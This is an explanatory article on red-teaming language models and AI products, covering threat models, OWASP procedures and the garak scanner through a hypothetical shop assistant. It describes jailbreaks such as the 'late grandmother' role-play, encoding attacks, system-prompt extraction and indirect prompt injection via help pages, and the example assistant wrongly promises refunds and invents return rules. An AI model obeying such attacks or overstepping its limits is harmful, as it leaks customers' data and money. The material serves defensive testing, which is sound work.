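# Red-Team Testing of Language Models and AI Systems: Its Layers and Its Tools

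## What red-team testing is and how its layers differ

Red-team testing means attacking an AI system on purpose to find out how it fails. The attacker may be a person typing messages into a chatbot, a program that sends thousands of prepared questions, or a second language model that reads each answer and writes a harder follow-up. The system may be a language model alone (a program that produces text in reply to text) or a product that contains one and has access to documents, customer records or payments. The team ends up with a set of inputs that led to outputs or actions the owners did not want, ideally with a rough estimate of how often each input works.

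Definitions differ on how much the attacker matters. The one-sentence glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) doesn't mention an adversary. It describes a "structured testing effort" to find an AI system's weak points, often with the developers' help and under controlled conditions. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) defines the practice as methodical probing of a system "as an adversary would". Actual practice falls somewhere between the two. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes operations at Microsoft in which the tester sometimes played a scammer and sometimes an ordinary user in distress, because a chatbot can also harm people who never tried to provoke it.

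### From war games to chatbots

The name "red team" comes from the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a table-top war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computer security by having teams attack classified systems and report the weak points.

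Military red teams also had the job of arguing against the plan. The US Army has a school at Fort Leavenworth that teaches officers to do this. Majumdar and colleagues think AI red teaming has mostly lost this role. In their view, companies attack models they have already built, whereas a traditional red team would have asked at the outset whether the problem needed AI at all.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed red teams for AI before chatbots were a mass product. Red-teaming of language models draws heavily on two papers from 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues used one model to write half a million questions for a chatbot, then used a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to pick out the offensive replies. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues had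 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attempts to get an assistant to behave badly, mostly in conversations of one to four turns. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, so even this large dataset reflects the habits of a fairly small group.

The term reached a wider public in August 2023, when the White House co-hosted a contest at the hacker conference DEF CON. Thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models, according to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). One task was to get a model to reveal a fake credit card number.

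### Benchmarks and penetration tests

A capability benchmark measures how much a model can do on average, using a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of marking them. A red team looks for the cases where the model fails. If an assistant handles 9,990 of 10,000 customers correctly, its average is excellent, but anyone who learns what the other ten typed can use the same inputs repeatedly.

Safety benchmarks are closer to red teaming, since they also consist of requests a model should refuse. Bullwinkel and colleagues still distinguish the two. They argue that a shared dataset makes models easy to compare but can only measure harms someone has already defined, whereas people attacking a particular product can find new ones. Ganguli and colleagues' group had earlier found, on fixed tests, that prompting a model to be helpful, honest and harmless made it safer. But when they had crowdworkers attack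 models given this prompt, the models were not significantly harder to break than plain ones. This is one result on models that are now old, but it shows that fixed tests and live attacks can give different results for the same safeguard.

The line is blurrier than either camp describes. The Frontier Model Forum's definition, which *STAR* (2024) adopts, also counts the search for harmful *capabilities* as red teaming. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) presents its open-source scanner as a tool for exploration and discovery rather than benchmarking, while CSET, in a review of 23 red-teaming resources, uses the same scanner as its typical example of a "benchmark-style" tool. CSET seems right about the form, since garak mostly runs stored attacks. Whether a run amounts to exploration depends on what the team does with the hits.

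In a conventional penetration test, specialists with the owner's permission try to break into a computer system through its software, network or passwords. AI products need this testing too. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a video-processing service with an outdated component that could have given an attacker access to internal resources through a malicious video file. The developers updated and isolated the component. Such flaws are usually reproducible, and an engineer can explain them. With a language model, the same message may fail one day and work the next for reasons no one can fully explain, and people may disagree about whether the reply was harmful.

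The attacks also look different because they consist mostly of ordinary language. NIST (2025) traces many of the weaknesses to the fact that a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, so a sentence in the data can act as an instruction. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, accordingly lists penetration testing and AI security testing as separate strategies in *AI security testing*, but recommends doing both together for systems that take actions.

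Computer-security specialists sometimes define red teaming more strictly. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), they use the term for modeling a particular adversary and mapping weaknesses from that adversary's point of view, whereas a penetration tester looks for vulnerabilities directly. Much of what AI companies still call red teaming would not meet this definition. CSET reports that some experts think trying out prompts on a chatbot is more like stress-testing software.

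### A shop assistant, and the basic terms

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant, a language model that answers customers from the shop's help pages, looks up their orders, and can issue refunds of up to $20 without anyone's approval. The developers have given it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. These instructions require it to be polite, stick to shop business, and discuss an order only with the customer who placed it.

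The **target** is what the team attacks. Here that could be the language model alone or the complete assistant with its help pages, order lookup and refund function. The team chooses the target in its threat model, where it states who might cause harm, with what access, to what system, and what would count as failure.

A **jailbreak** is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. For example, if an assistant is supposed to refuse homework requests, a pupil could jailbreak it by asking it to write a product description of a history book and include a full essay on the French Revolution in it.

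**Prompt injection** is text that makes a system follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the chat. For example, a customer tells a shop's assistant to forget the shop's rules and talk like a pirate, and it does. It is indirect when the text is in something else the system reads. For example, an attacker adds a line to a help page telling AI assistants to recommend a certain umbrella, and a customer who asks about delivery times gets advice on umbrellas. NIST points out that the ordinary user is often the victim in indirect attacks. Jailbreaks and direct injections overlap a lot. The pirate request is both if the shop's instructions rule out pirate talk.

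A **guardrail** is a filter or rule around a model that blocks or changes inputs, outputs or actions. Examples include a filter that blanks out anything resembling a card number and a check in the payment software that rejects refunds above $20. The model's own tendency to refuse is not a guardrail, because training builds it into the model.

A **scorer** determines whether an attack succeeded. For the pirate test, it could be a search for the word "ahoy". This takes little compute, but it misses pirate talk that doesn't include the word and raises a false alarm if the shop sells a board game called Ahoy. Real scorers can be nearly as simple. For one well-known family of jailbreaks, garak searches the reply for phrases such as "successfully jailbroken". A scorer can also be a classifier or a second language model that assesses the reply (a judge model). CSET found AI-powered scorers in more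 than half of the evaluation tools it reviewed.

The **attack success rate** is the number of attacks that the scorer counts as successful, divided by the number the team tried. If 6 of 200 messages produce pirate talk, the rate is 3%. In the experiment by Perez and colleagues, about 500,000 questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. The researchers then trained the question-writing model with rewards for provoking offensive replies, and the rate rose above 40% with the same chatbot and the same classifier. The question-writing model had settled on one pattern that worked, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". A success rate therefore describes the attacks at least as much as the target, and anyone quoting one should say which attacks produced it.

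### The four layers

Teams commonly begin with tests that are broad and cheap and move on to narrower, more expensive ones.

| Layer | What goes in | What it can find | What it misses | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline scan | Hundreds or thousands of ready-made attacks, mostly single messages | Known weaknesses, quickly | Failures peculiar to the product, or that take several messages | Low: mostly computer time |
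| Framework-specific tests | Tests chosen or written for each category of a published risk list | Failures in the listed categories, in the product's own setting | Risks the list leaves out | Low to medium: someone has to adapt the tests |
| Multi-turn tests | One goal, which a person or an attacker model pursues over several messages | Refusals that give way in the course of a conversation | Attacks through documents and tools, unless the team adds them | Medium to high: many messages per attempt |
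| Tests of agents and complete applications | Attacks by every route into the running system: chat, documents, tool results | Wrong actions, leaked data, missing checks | Breadth, since each scenario takes long to prepare | High: a realistic test copy, plus AI and security skills |

The agent in the last row is a system in which the model not only generates text but also takes actions, such as calling a refund function.

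Practitioners use this layering by habit. No standards body has made it a rule, and CSET finds few established standards or best practices in the field generally. NIST mentions that an evaluation can include broad automated assessments and targeted red teaming by experts, which roughly match the two ends of the table. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) instead divides the work into eight project phases, from planning and reconnaissance to reporting and remediation. Most of the table could fit into one of those phases, exploitation. The table's rows also overlap. For example, garak can sort its results under OWASP's risk categories after a scan, and some of its probes (packaged sets of test inputs, each aimed at one weakness) adapt to the target's replies.

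A baseline scan might reveal that the shop's assistant recites its system prompt to anyone who asks in a well-known way. Stored attacks can be good at finding this flaw. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of system prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. But a scan cannot cover much of what people might type, and Derczynski and colleagues themselves say that a set plan makes an audit brittle.

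The usual starting point for framework-specific tests is OWASP's Top 10 for large language model (LLM) applications. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first and the disclosure of sensitive information second. To test a shop's assistant for the second risk, a tester might check whether a customer who enters somebody else's order number is given that person's address. A generic scan is unlikely to include this test because its author knew nothing about the shop's orders.

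A multi-turn test might reveal a more gradual failure. For example, a customer asks for a refund on a swimsuit she has worn, and the assistant correctly declines. After ten friendly messages about a ruined holiday, it promises her an exception. OWASP warns that a system's resistance to single messages does not predict its resistance over a whole session, and advises teams to test the two separately.

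A test of the complete application can bypass the conversation. OWASP recommends sending commands directly to the software that controls access to the tools, without going through the model, because a limit that exists only in the system prompt gives no protection against injection. In the shop, the tester sends a refund order for $500 and the payment system pays it. The $20 limit existed only in the assistant's instructions, and a tester using the chat window could not have discovered this as long as the model kept declining larger refunds.

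## Choosing the threat model, the target and the access

Before she sent anything, the tester who got $500 out of the shop's payment system had chosen a threat model (an attacker who can reach the payment software), a target (the whole product) and a level of access (a connection that customers lack). Teams often leave such choices unstated. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) repeats the criticism that jailbreak research keeps its threat models implicit and pursues small gains in attack success rate, with little attention to the resulting harm.

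### The parts of a threat model

CSET divides a threat model into six parts: the AI system, its privileges (what it can read and do), the people involved, the vulnerability, the resulting harm, and the hoped-for defence. One of its examples is a company assistant that can read and send email. An attacker hides instructions in a message, and the assistant sends private company data to the attacker. In another example, which has no attacker, an ordinary user asks a general chatbot for legal advice, gets a false answer, and may face a fine for using it in court.

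The threat model determines which tests are in scope and which outputs count as failures. CSET compares this to a bank testing its vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives its red team lockpicks, and if it fears a smooth talker, it gives the team personnel files. The vault may pass the first test and still fail the second.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the harm, rather than a list of attacks, and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it. A beginner's guide in Indicator, by the founder of a red team at Google, suggests a similar order, in which testers define the harms, invent the people who might cause or suffer them, and only then write prompts. Testers can also drop attacks that depend on abilities the system lacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of base64, an encoding that turns text into apparent gibberish. If a small model can't read base64,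 attacks written in it are probably a waste of effort.

They also think a harmful reply is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker works to get it, so the shop needs at least two threat models.

| Part | A dishonest customer | An ordinary customer |
|---|---|---|
| System | The complete assistant, including order lookup and refunds | The complete assistant, including the help pages |
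| Privileges | Reads order records; pays refunds up to $20 | Tells customers the shop's rules |
| People | Someone with an account, another person's order number and a free evening | Someone in a hurry who wants to return an opened game |
| Vulnerability | The order lookup trusts whatever the customer types about who they are | The assistant invents a rule when the help pages have none |
| Harm | A stranger learns a customer's home address | The customer pays for postage and gets no refund |
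| Expected defence | The order software releases only orders from the logged-in account | The assistant admits that it doesn't know and fetches a colleague |
| Failure | Any part of another customer's address reaches the chat, even once | The assistant states a return rule that the shop doesn't have |

The last row is an addition to CSET's six parts, so that the team decides what counts as a failure before seeing the replies. The two columns also need different tests. A library of jailbreaks is of little use for the opened game, where the tester needs many plausible ways to ask an innocent question.

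### The model alone or the whole product

The easiest target to test is the model alone, without the shop's instructions, help pages, tools and guardrails. But the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) warns that a secure, well-tested model from an outside provider doesn't guarantee a secure system. Sinha and colleagues add that safe components can be vulnerable in combination, and that insecure components can form a secure system if it has proper controls. If the shop's model promises $500 to anyone who asks, the damage is limited as long as the payment software checks the amount. But if the order lookup gives customers' addresses to anyone, a well-behaved model does little to protect them.

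Published figures for a single model can vary widely with the setting. VentureBeat reports that in prompt-injection results from February 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Newer models do much better, but the setting still matters. According to The Decoder, the later Claude Opus 5 had an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software, but 2.0% after 15 attempts in a general test by the security firm Gray Swan.

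It is less clear how much of the resistance comes from the model and how much from the software around it. *ACEA* (2026) describes an arena where AI attackers compete against AI defenders. Using a weaker model for the defence changed nothing as long as the defensive software stayed the same, but weaker defensive software let some attacks through. The model under attack also seemed to matter. With the weakest defence, changing that model moved the attack success rate from 13% to 70%, though one target had faced the attacker in a different state, which may explain part of the gap.

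*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) credits the model itself with more of the resistance to attacks. The researchers tried techniques from earlier papers on web-browsing agents, and all 40 attempts failed. When they removed the protective instructions from the prompt, the agents still resisted, so the researchers attributed the resistance to the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. With only 40 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%.

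A team can check this in its own product by rerunning a failed attack with one safeguard switched off. If the attack now works, the product depends on that safeguard to stop it. Majumdar and colleagues therefore treat model tests and system tests as complementary. But only a test of the complete product can show what a customer would get.

### Why the test should match production

OWASP advises testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. It also recommends sending attacks to the application's interface instead of directly to the model, so that the test includes the filters. If the shop's test account lacks permission to issue refunds, the test can't reveal a wrongful refund. The old results may no longer hold if the shop switches to a new model a week later.

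Even the name of the underlying model may not identify the target of a test precisely enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations with different levels of safeguards. Testers also need to record which model produced each reply. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined a researcher's examples of allegedly dangerous output from Claude Fable 5 and concluded that some had not come from that model.

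Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, explain that testing a model without safeguards can give developers an early idea of its capabilities and risks, but new safeguards may soon make the results obsolete. A version close to release may still lack the detection and enforcement measures that protect the public product. Testing the released product shows its true safety profile, but by then users already have access to it.

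The Japan AI Safety Institute notes that tests on a live system can slow down the service, interfere with its alarms, and degrade the system if it learns from its users. Testing a separate copy avoids most of these problems, though the results may differ from production. The shop could build a copy with invented customers and play money, as long as the $20 limit is in the same place as in the real system. Sinha and colleagues want both sides to agree on rules of engagement beforehand, including the scope, the red lines and legal protection for testers who act in good faith. If the model belongs to an outside provider, the provider's terms of use also apply.

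### How much the testers can see

Black-box testers can only send inputs and observe the outputs, while white-box testers can also inspect the system's internals. "Grey-box" has no settled meaning. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), it means a partial view into the system's operations, such as the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for a company that runs someone else's model and has the logs, prompts, document store and records of tool use, but not the weights. The shop is probably in this position. *Frontier AI Auditing* also has a separate category, "outside-the-box", for source code, training data and the developer's internal test results. It is safer to list what the testers had access to than to rely on these labels.

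The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends deciding the testers' level of access separately for each component. The shop's testers might have only black-box access to the provider's model but full access to the system prompt and the refund code.

Black-box testing comes closest to an outsider's position, but it finds some flaws slowly. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that sampling can't efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs, so the results depend on the techniques the testers choose. Someone reading the refund code might notice in minutes that it never checks the amount. But a successful attack by testers who can read the code doesn't show that a customer would have found the same attack. Giving testers the system prompt distorts the result less, since attackers can often extract it anyway.

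Few attackers have the weights of a commercial model, and Bullwinkel and colleagues find that simple handwritten attacks often work as well as methods that need the weights. But a determined attacker can sometimes build a substitute model. OWASP gives the example of a model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The tester, playing an attacker who can't steal the model, trains another one on a database of horse pictures. The tester then uses full access to this substitute to create misleading images and tries them on the original, where some of them also work.

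The team also has to choose between breadth and depth. With 10,000 messages, it can try 10,000 attacks once each, or 50 attacks 200 times each. Single attempts can miss weaknesses. In the graphical-interface tests of Opus 4.6, the attack success rate rose from 17.8% on a single attempt to 78.6% with repeated attempts. But the deep test covers only 50 ideas, so breadth seems the better start for a new product whose weak points nobody knows. For the leaked address, the shop should repeat each attack many times, because one success is enough to do harm.

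### When a result is unacceptable

The same output can be harmless in one product and a serious failure in another. A chatbot can usually guess the price of a used car without causing a problem, but OWASP lists the same behaviour at a car dealership as an example of a failure and asks whether the quoted price would be legally binding. The severity of offensive language depends on the audience and on what users have been told to expect. The severity of dangerous information depends partly on how easily people could find it elsewhere.

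Anthropic used this last argument in the dispute over Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, the company said that the outputs the model did produce contained only general information from public sources. A developer has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it is fair to ask whether a jailbreak reveals anything new. If it produces only what a web search would have, it has defeated the model's refusal without necessarily giving anyone a new ability to do harm.

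### The OWASP procedure

OWASP's general approach to AI security testing has eight steps. The team defines its objectives and scope, studies the system, identifies threats, writes attack scenarios, runs them, assesses the risks, plans fixes, and retests after the fixes are made. The *AI Exchange*, OWASP's online guide to AI security, gives a more detailed procedure for prompt injection.

1. The team collects known attacks from a public repository or a testing tool and checks that they cover the main strategies, such as overriding instructions or hiding text in an encoding. It sets aside attacks whose success the shop would accept, such as pirate talk, in case the shop changes its mind.
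2. It tailors the attacks to the shop. A generic request for secrets becomes a request for another customer's address, and further attacks aim at the refund function.
3. It pairs each attack with a detection method, so that most of the test can run automatically. OWASP's simple example is a request for someone's phone number, paired with a search for any series of digits. In the shop, this would raise a false alarm at every order number. For refunds, it is better to check the payment records than the assistant's words. Some harmful replies need a judge model or a person.
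4. It includes the channels through which untrusted data enters. The tester puts an instruction into a document and sends it along the route that real documents take, through the same filters. Pasting the text into the chat would skip that route.
5. It adds variations, such as synonyms, encodings or different formatting, to see whether they get past the detection of attacks. OWASP gives limited weight to resistance at this step, because tools for making variations are widely available. Resistance mainly rules out people who are just playing around.
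6. It runs the test several times. In *ACEA*, three runs of the same pairing gave success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%, so a team that ran the test only once might have reported a rate of zero. Japan AI Safety Institute advises fixing the number of repetitions and the criteria for success.
7. It examines the successes and rates the harm. A leaked address is worse than a rude joke, even if the joke appears more often.
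8. It decides whether the shop can accept that harm, given how likely the attack is. OWASP tells testers to assume that attackers know the attacks in the set. For a poisoned help page, the likelihood also depends on whether an attacker can change the page unnoticed. A quick response to an alert may make a risk acceptable, but a low observed frequency is no reason to dismiss a severe outcome.
9. It reruns the test regularly, and at least before deployment, with updated attacks and detection methods.

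OWASP also calls for tests with harmless requests. An assistant that refuses everything would pass the attack tests and be useless to customers.

In its guidance on agents and document retrieval, OWASP tells testers to report untested areas explicitly as findings. If a report doesn't mention an area, readers can easily assume that testers found no problems there, when the team may only have run out of time. The Japan AI Safety Institute cautions that a real attacker may still succeed even where every test attack failed. Suppose the shop's testers cover the chat and the help pages but not the product descriptions that suppliers upload. If they list this as a finding, the shop can pay for another week of testing, stop the assistant from reading those descriptions, or knowingly accept the risk.

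## The baseline scan

The shop could start a baseline scan with garak on Friday afternoon and read the results on Monday, and nobody would have to think up an attack. garak is an open-source command-line program that NVIDIA maintains. Version 0.18, current in early December 2026, has more than 190 probes, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. Derczynski and colleagues modelled it on Nmap, which maps a computer network by sending out small packets of data and analysing what comes back, but garak sends prompts instead of packets.

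### One test from start to finish

The shop may want to know whether a customer can get its assistant to repeat abusive text by encoding it in base64, which a simple word filter wouldn't recognise. garak has a family of probes for this, one for each of about twenty encodings, including Morse code and Braille.

The first component is the generator, which connects garak to the target. It logs in, sends a message, retries if the connection drops, and returns the reply. Despite its name, it doesn't write attacks. It can connect to a bare model or to the web address of the shop's complete assistant.

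A probe supplies the inputs and creates a record for each one. Garak's *Key Concepts and Classes* defines this record as an attempt, one unique try at breaking the target. If the shop has switched on a converter (a buff, in garak's vocabulary), the attempt goes through it before reaching the assistant. The converter may paraphrase, translate, encode or lowercase the text. Derczynski and colleagues compare this to fuzzing, in which security testers feed a program many slightly altered inputs to see what breaks it. According to garak's reference pages, a converter that translates the input can also translate the reply back.

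The generator then sends the message five times by default and adds the replies to the attempt. A detector, garak's term for a scorer, checks each reply for one kind of failure, in this case the presence of the decoded text. It gives each reply a score between 0 and 1, and the default threshold for a hit is 0.5. Detectors can make mistakes. An evaluator uses the scores to count passes and failures for that probe and detector. The harness runs all the selected probes through this process.

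garak's *Reporting* lists three output files: a full record of every attempt, a summary to read in a browser, and a hit log containing only the attacks that the detectors counted as successful. The shop's tester should probably open the hit log first, since it has the actual replies, and a few minutes of reading will often show whether a detector has mistaken an order number for something worse.

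### How the calls add up

The screen shows a row for each pair of probe and detector, ending in a result such as 840/840. The first number counts the replies that seemed fine and the second counts all replies. The row doesn't show the number of replies per prompt, so 840 replies could come from 168 prompts at five replies each, or from 84 at ten, which was the default when NVIDIA used the same example in December 2024.

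A row of 835/840 could also mean either that one prompt failed all five times or that five prompts failed once each. A prompt that failed every time would be a reliable attack that the shop should fix at once. Five single failures might be weak attacks or detector mistakes. The shop has to read the log to tell these cases apart.

For a probe with stored prompts, the number of calls is a simple product:

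calls = prompts × versions of each prompt × repeats

With 168 prompts, one version of each and five repeats, the probe makes 840 calls. If the shop adds a converter that writes three paraphrases of every prompt, garak by default sends only the paraphrases, so the probe makes 168 × 3 × 5 = 2,520 calls. If the shop sets garak to keep the original as well, there are four versions and 3,360 calls. A converter that puts each prompt in lower case adds no calls at the default setting, because it replaces each prompt with a single converted version.

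Over a whole scan, this adds up to a lot of requests. NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration*, which documents a service that runs garak, puts the default audit at approximately 79,070 requests, with three repeats and no converters. If every probe scaled in proportion, five repeats would bring that to roughly 130,000, and adding the three paraphrases would bring it to nearly 400,000. If each reply took one second, the default audit would take 22 hours with one request at a time, or about 41 minutes with the configuration's setting of 32 in parallel. The shop's model provider would presumably bill for every request.

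An earlier version of the same default audit made about 29,000 requests, according to NVIDIA. A useful description of a test therefore gives the version, the probes, the converters and the number of repeats, rather than just saying "We ran the default scan".

### Static, dynamic and adaptive probes

garak combines three kinds of probe. A static probe sends stored prompts in a fixed order. A dynamic probe builds prompts during the run, for example by filling a template. Ten characters, ten actions and ten topics are enough for a thousand different prompts, though they will all resemble one another. An adaptive probe uses the target's replies to write its next message.

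To build one such probe for garak, Derczynski and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on conversations from Ganguli and colleagues' dataset in which the assistant had given toxic replies. The trained model receives the target's last reply and writes the next message. It got toxic replies from all seven models in the experiment. The rates ranged from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, an openly available model, and GPT-4's rate was 2.9%. These are old models, and the researchers held only ten or twenty conversations with each (their paper gives both figures), so the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may be chance. Still, the experiment shows that a very weak attacker model can find failures in much stronger targets if it can react to their replies.

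The simple formula for the number of calls also doesn't work for adaptive probes. If the target gives five different replies to the opening message, an adaptive garak probe can write a follow-up to each. Those five follow-ups can lead to 25 more, then 125, then 625. garak limits a conversation to ten calls by default, but in this worst case a separate limit on total attempts would stop the probe during the fifth turn. The shop would have paid for hundreds of conversations, none longer than five turns.

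The default audit saves a great deal of computing by replaying recorded attacks. It includes stored results from AutoDAN, GCG and TAP, three methods that generate jailbreaks automatically, but doesn't run the methods themselves. Derczynski and colleagues point out that attacks from AutoDAN and GCG often transfer from one model to another. However, a replayed attack can't adapt if the shop's assistant almost complies. Derczynski and colleagues suggest generating new attacks with AutoDAN and GCG when a well-protected model recognises the stored ones.

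### Technique and intent

One well-known jailbreak asks the model to play the user's late grandmother, who used to tell bedtime stories about something the model should refuse to discuss. The default audit contains four probes for it: one for ethnic slurs, one for instructions for making harmful substances, and two for product keys for different versions of Windows. Someone who wanted to test whether the same jailbreak could persuade a model to grant a refund would have to write a fifth probe.

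garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes a way around this. It separates the technique, which is how an attack is delivered, from the intent, which is the behaviour that the attack tries to produce. The grandmother is a technique. Giving away product keys is an intent, and so is producing hate speech. garak keeps the intents in a tree with four branches (chat, tasks, meta and safety) and stores a short, plain request for each. A probe that supports the new system takes those plain requests and wraps its technique around each of them. If the user doesn't choose any intents, garak goes through the whole safety branch.

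The documentation described Context-Aware Scanning as experimental and incomplete in July 2026, and garak lacked tests for some of the behaviours in the tree. But the separation is useful even on paper. The shop's tester could write ten plain versions of each of three requests, apply three techniques to them, and collect five replies to every message. That is 50 replies per cell and 600 calls in all. The numbers in this table are invented:

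| Technique | Reveal another customer's address | Promise a refund above $20 | Recite the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, just the plain request | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Late grandmother | 0 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Translation into Welsh | 6 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Base64 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

A single success rate for each technique would hide most of this. Only the Welsh messages got anybody's address, but Welsh would look like the lesser problem because its success rate averaged over the three intents is 35%, compared with 41% for the grandmother technique.

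garak can build such a grid in its report. It counts unusable replies separately, so a cell may read 0/0, which means that the target never produced a reply the detector could score. It would be a mistake to read that as a successful defence.

### Asking with no attack

The first row of the table is a control. It contains the requests as an ordinary customer might type them, with no technique applied, and it shows that the assistant recites its system prompt to almost anyone who asks. Without that row, the grandmother technique would appear to be very effective at extracting the system prompt, since it succeeded 47 times in 50. The shop should fix the leak, but work on resisting the grandmother technique in particular would be wasted.

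leondz (2024) made the case for this control in a proposal to add it to garak. If a model gives drug-making instructions in response to a base64 request, that may look like an exciting discovery. But if the model gives the same instructions when someone simply asks for them, the encoding has made no difference. Two years later, Context-Aware Scanning adopts the same reasoning. It uses the term "observed policy" for what the target does when nobody attacks it.

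An owner also needs a policy in the more usual sense, a statement of what the target *should* do. Derczynski and colleagues say that without one there is no failure mode. The owner can find failures that need no attacker by comparing the plain replies with the shop's rules, which is the only test needed for the ordinary customer with the opened game. Comparing the attacked replies with the plain ones then shows what the attack added.

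The control can also reveal that a technique makes an attack less effective. In the invented table, base64 cuts the successes against the system prompt from 46 to 3, perhaps because the assistant can't read most of the encoded messages. A tester who had sent only encoded requests would have thought the system prompt fairly safe. This could happen with garak's default settings, because a scan with converters leaves out the original prompts unless the tester switches them back on. According to garak's *Writing a Probe*, a probe built for many intents sends the plain request unchanged unless its author adds a technique, so a control takes very little code.

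Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* describes a garak-based tool, still in preview, that first sends each test prompt unmodified as a control. A judge model decides whether the target complied. The tool then runs attacks only on the prompts that the target refused. It starts with hostile system prompts, then translates the prompts into Mandarin, and finally uses an attacker model that writes new prompts in response to the refusals. It stops testing a prompt once an attack succeeds.

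This saves calls, but it makes the success rates harder to interpret. Red Hat's headline success rate counts every prompt that got a harmful reply under any strategy, including the unmodified baseline. If 30 of 100 prompts work with no attack and the attacks then work on 14 of the other 70, the headline rate is 44%, although the attacks worked on only 20% of the prompts they were tried on. Later attacks are also tried only on the prompts that earlier ones failed on, so their lower rates don't show that they are weaker.

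Chance can also make the baseline scan misclassify a prompt. Red Hat's tool collects two replies per prompt by default. If a plain request works one time in five, both replies will be refusals 64% of the time, and the prompt will be passed to the attacks as one the target refuses. A technique that has no effect would then still succeed at least once in two further replies 36% of the time. It is therefore safer to repeat the control as many times as the attack and compare the two rates, as the table does, than to rely on one or two refusals.

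### What a scan misses

Stored attacks become less effective over time. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that this problem affects their own adaptive probe. Its training conversations had been public for some time, and developers had used them to teach models what *not* to say, so a target may well have seen them before. A model can learn to refuse a famous jailbreak and still fall for a new version of the same trick. Developers also have a reason to prepare for the attacks in widely used scanners. garak can save its successful attacks and use them to retrain the attacker model, which helps, but the new training data comes only from attacks that worked on targets it has already scanned.

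Generic tests also miss the shop's own rules, such as the one about worn swimsuits, and this matters more to the shop. Red Hat's eight default categories, which include hate speech, violence and fraud, don't cover such rules, but its tool lets users add categories by describing them in ordinary language. In Red Hat's example, an imaginary bank wants to test questions about executives' pay and requests to renegotiate a debt. A model then writes the test prompts. The shop could describe "prompts in which customers seek a refund for goods they have used", though someone would still have to tell the judge model what the correct answer is. For teams that write their own garak probe, the garak documentation gives thirty varied prompts as a reasonable minimum.

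garak also assesses only text. In 2024 Derczynski and colleagues excluded insufficient access controls from its scope, and although the scanner can now connect to complete applications and has a probe for agents, it would probably have missed the $500 refund, since that flaw was in the payment software.

A scan in which every row is clean shows only that the detectors, which can miss successful attacks, flagged none on this occasion. Five clean replies to an input are weak evidence that it doesn't work, because an attack that works one time in ten will fail five times in a row 59% of the time. The scan provides no evidence about inputs it didn't include. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that garak cannot give comprehensive answers about a model's security.

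Sometimes the attacks never reach the model. When Derczynski and colleagues tried their toxic conversations on Cohere's models, the company's service rejected so many messages that they couldn't get full results. Such a filter may be a good defence. But Red Hat's tool counts any error code from the target as a refusal, without using the judge model, so an assistant that crashes partway through a scan might appear very well-behaved. The tester should check the number of errors before trusting a good result.

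### Catching regressions

A scan is best at repeating the same few thousand questions after every change, and none of these objections applies to that use. The age of the attacks matters less here because the shop is comparing the assistant with its own earlier behaviour. If an attack failed in March and works in April, something has changed.

Changes that look like improvements can introduce new weaknesses. In NVIDIA's results from the encoding probes, an older OpenAI model, a small relative of GPT-3, was vulnerable to only two of the encodings. The newer ChatGPT was much more susceptible, probably because it had learned to read the encodings. A team that upgraded from the older model to ChatGPT would have gained a better assistant but also new vulnerabilities, and a tester relying on the earlier results would have had no reason to look for them.

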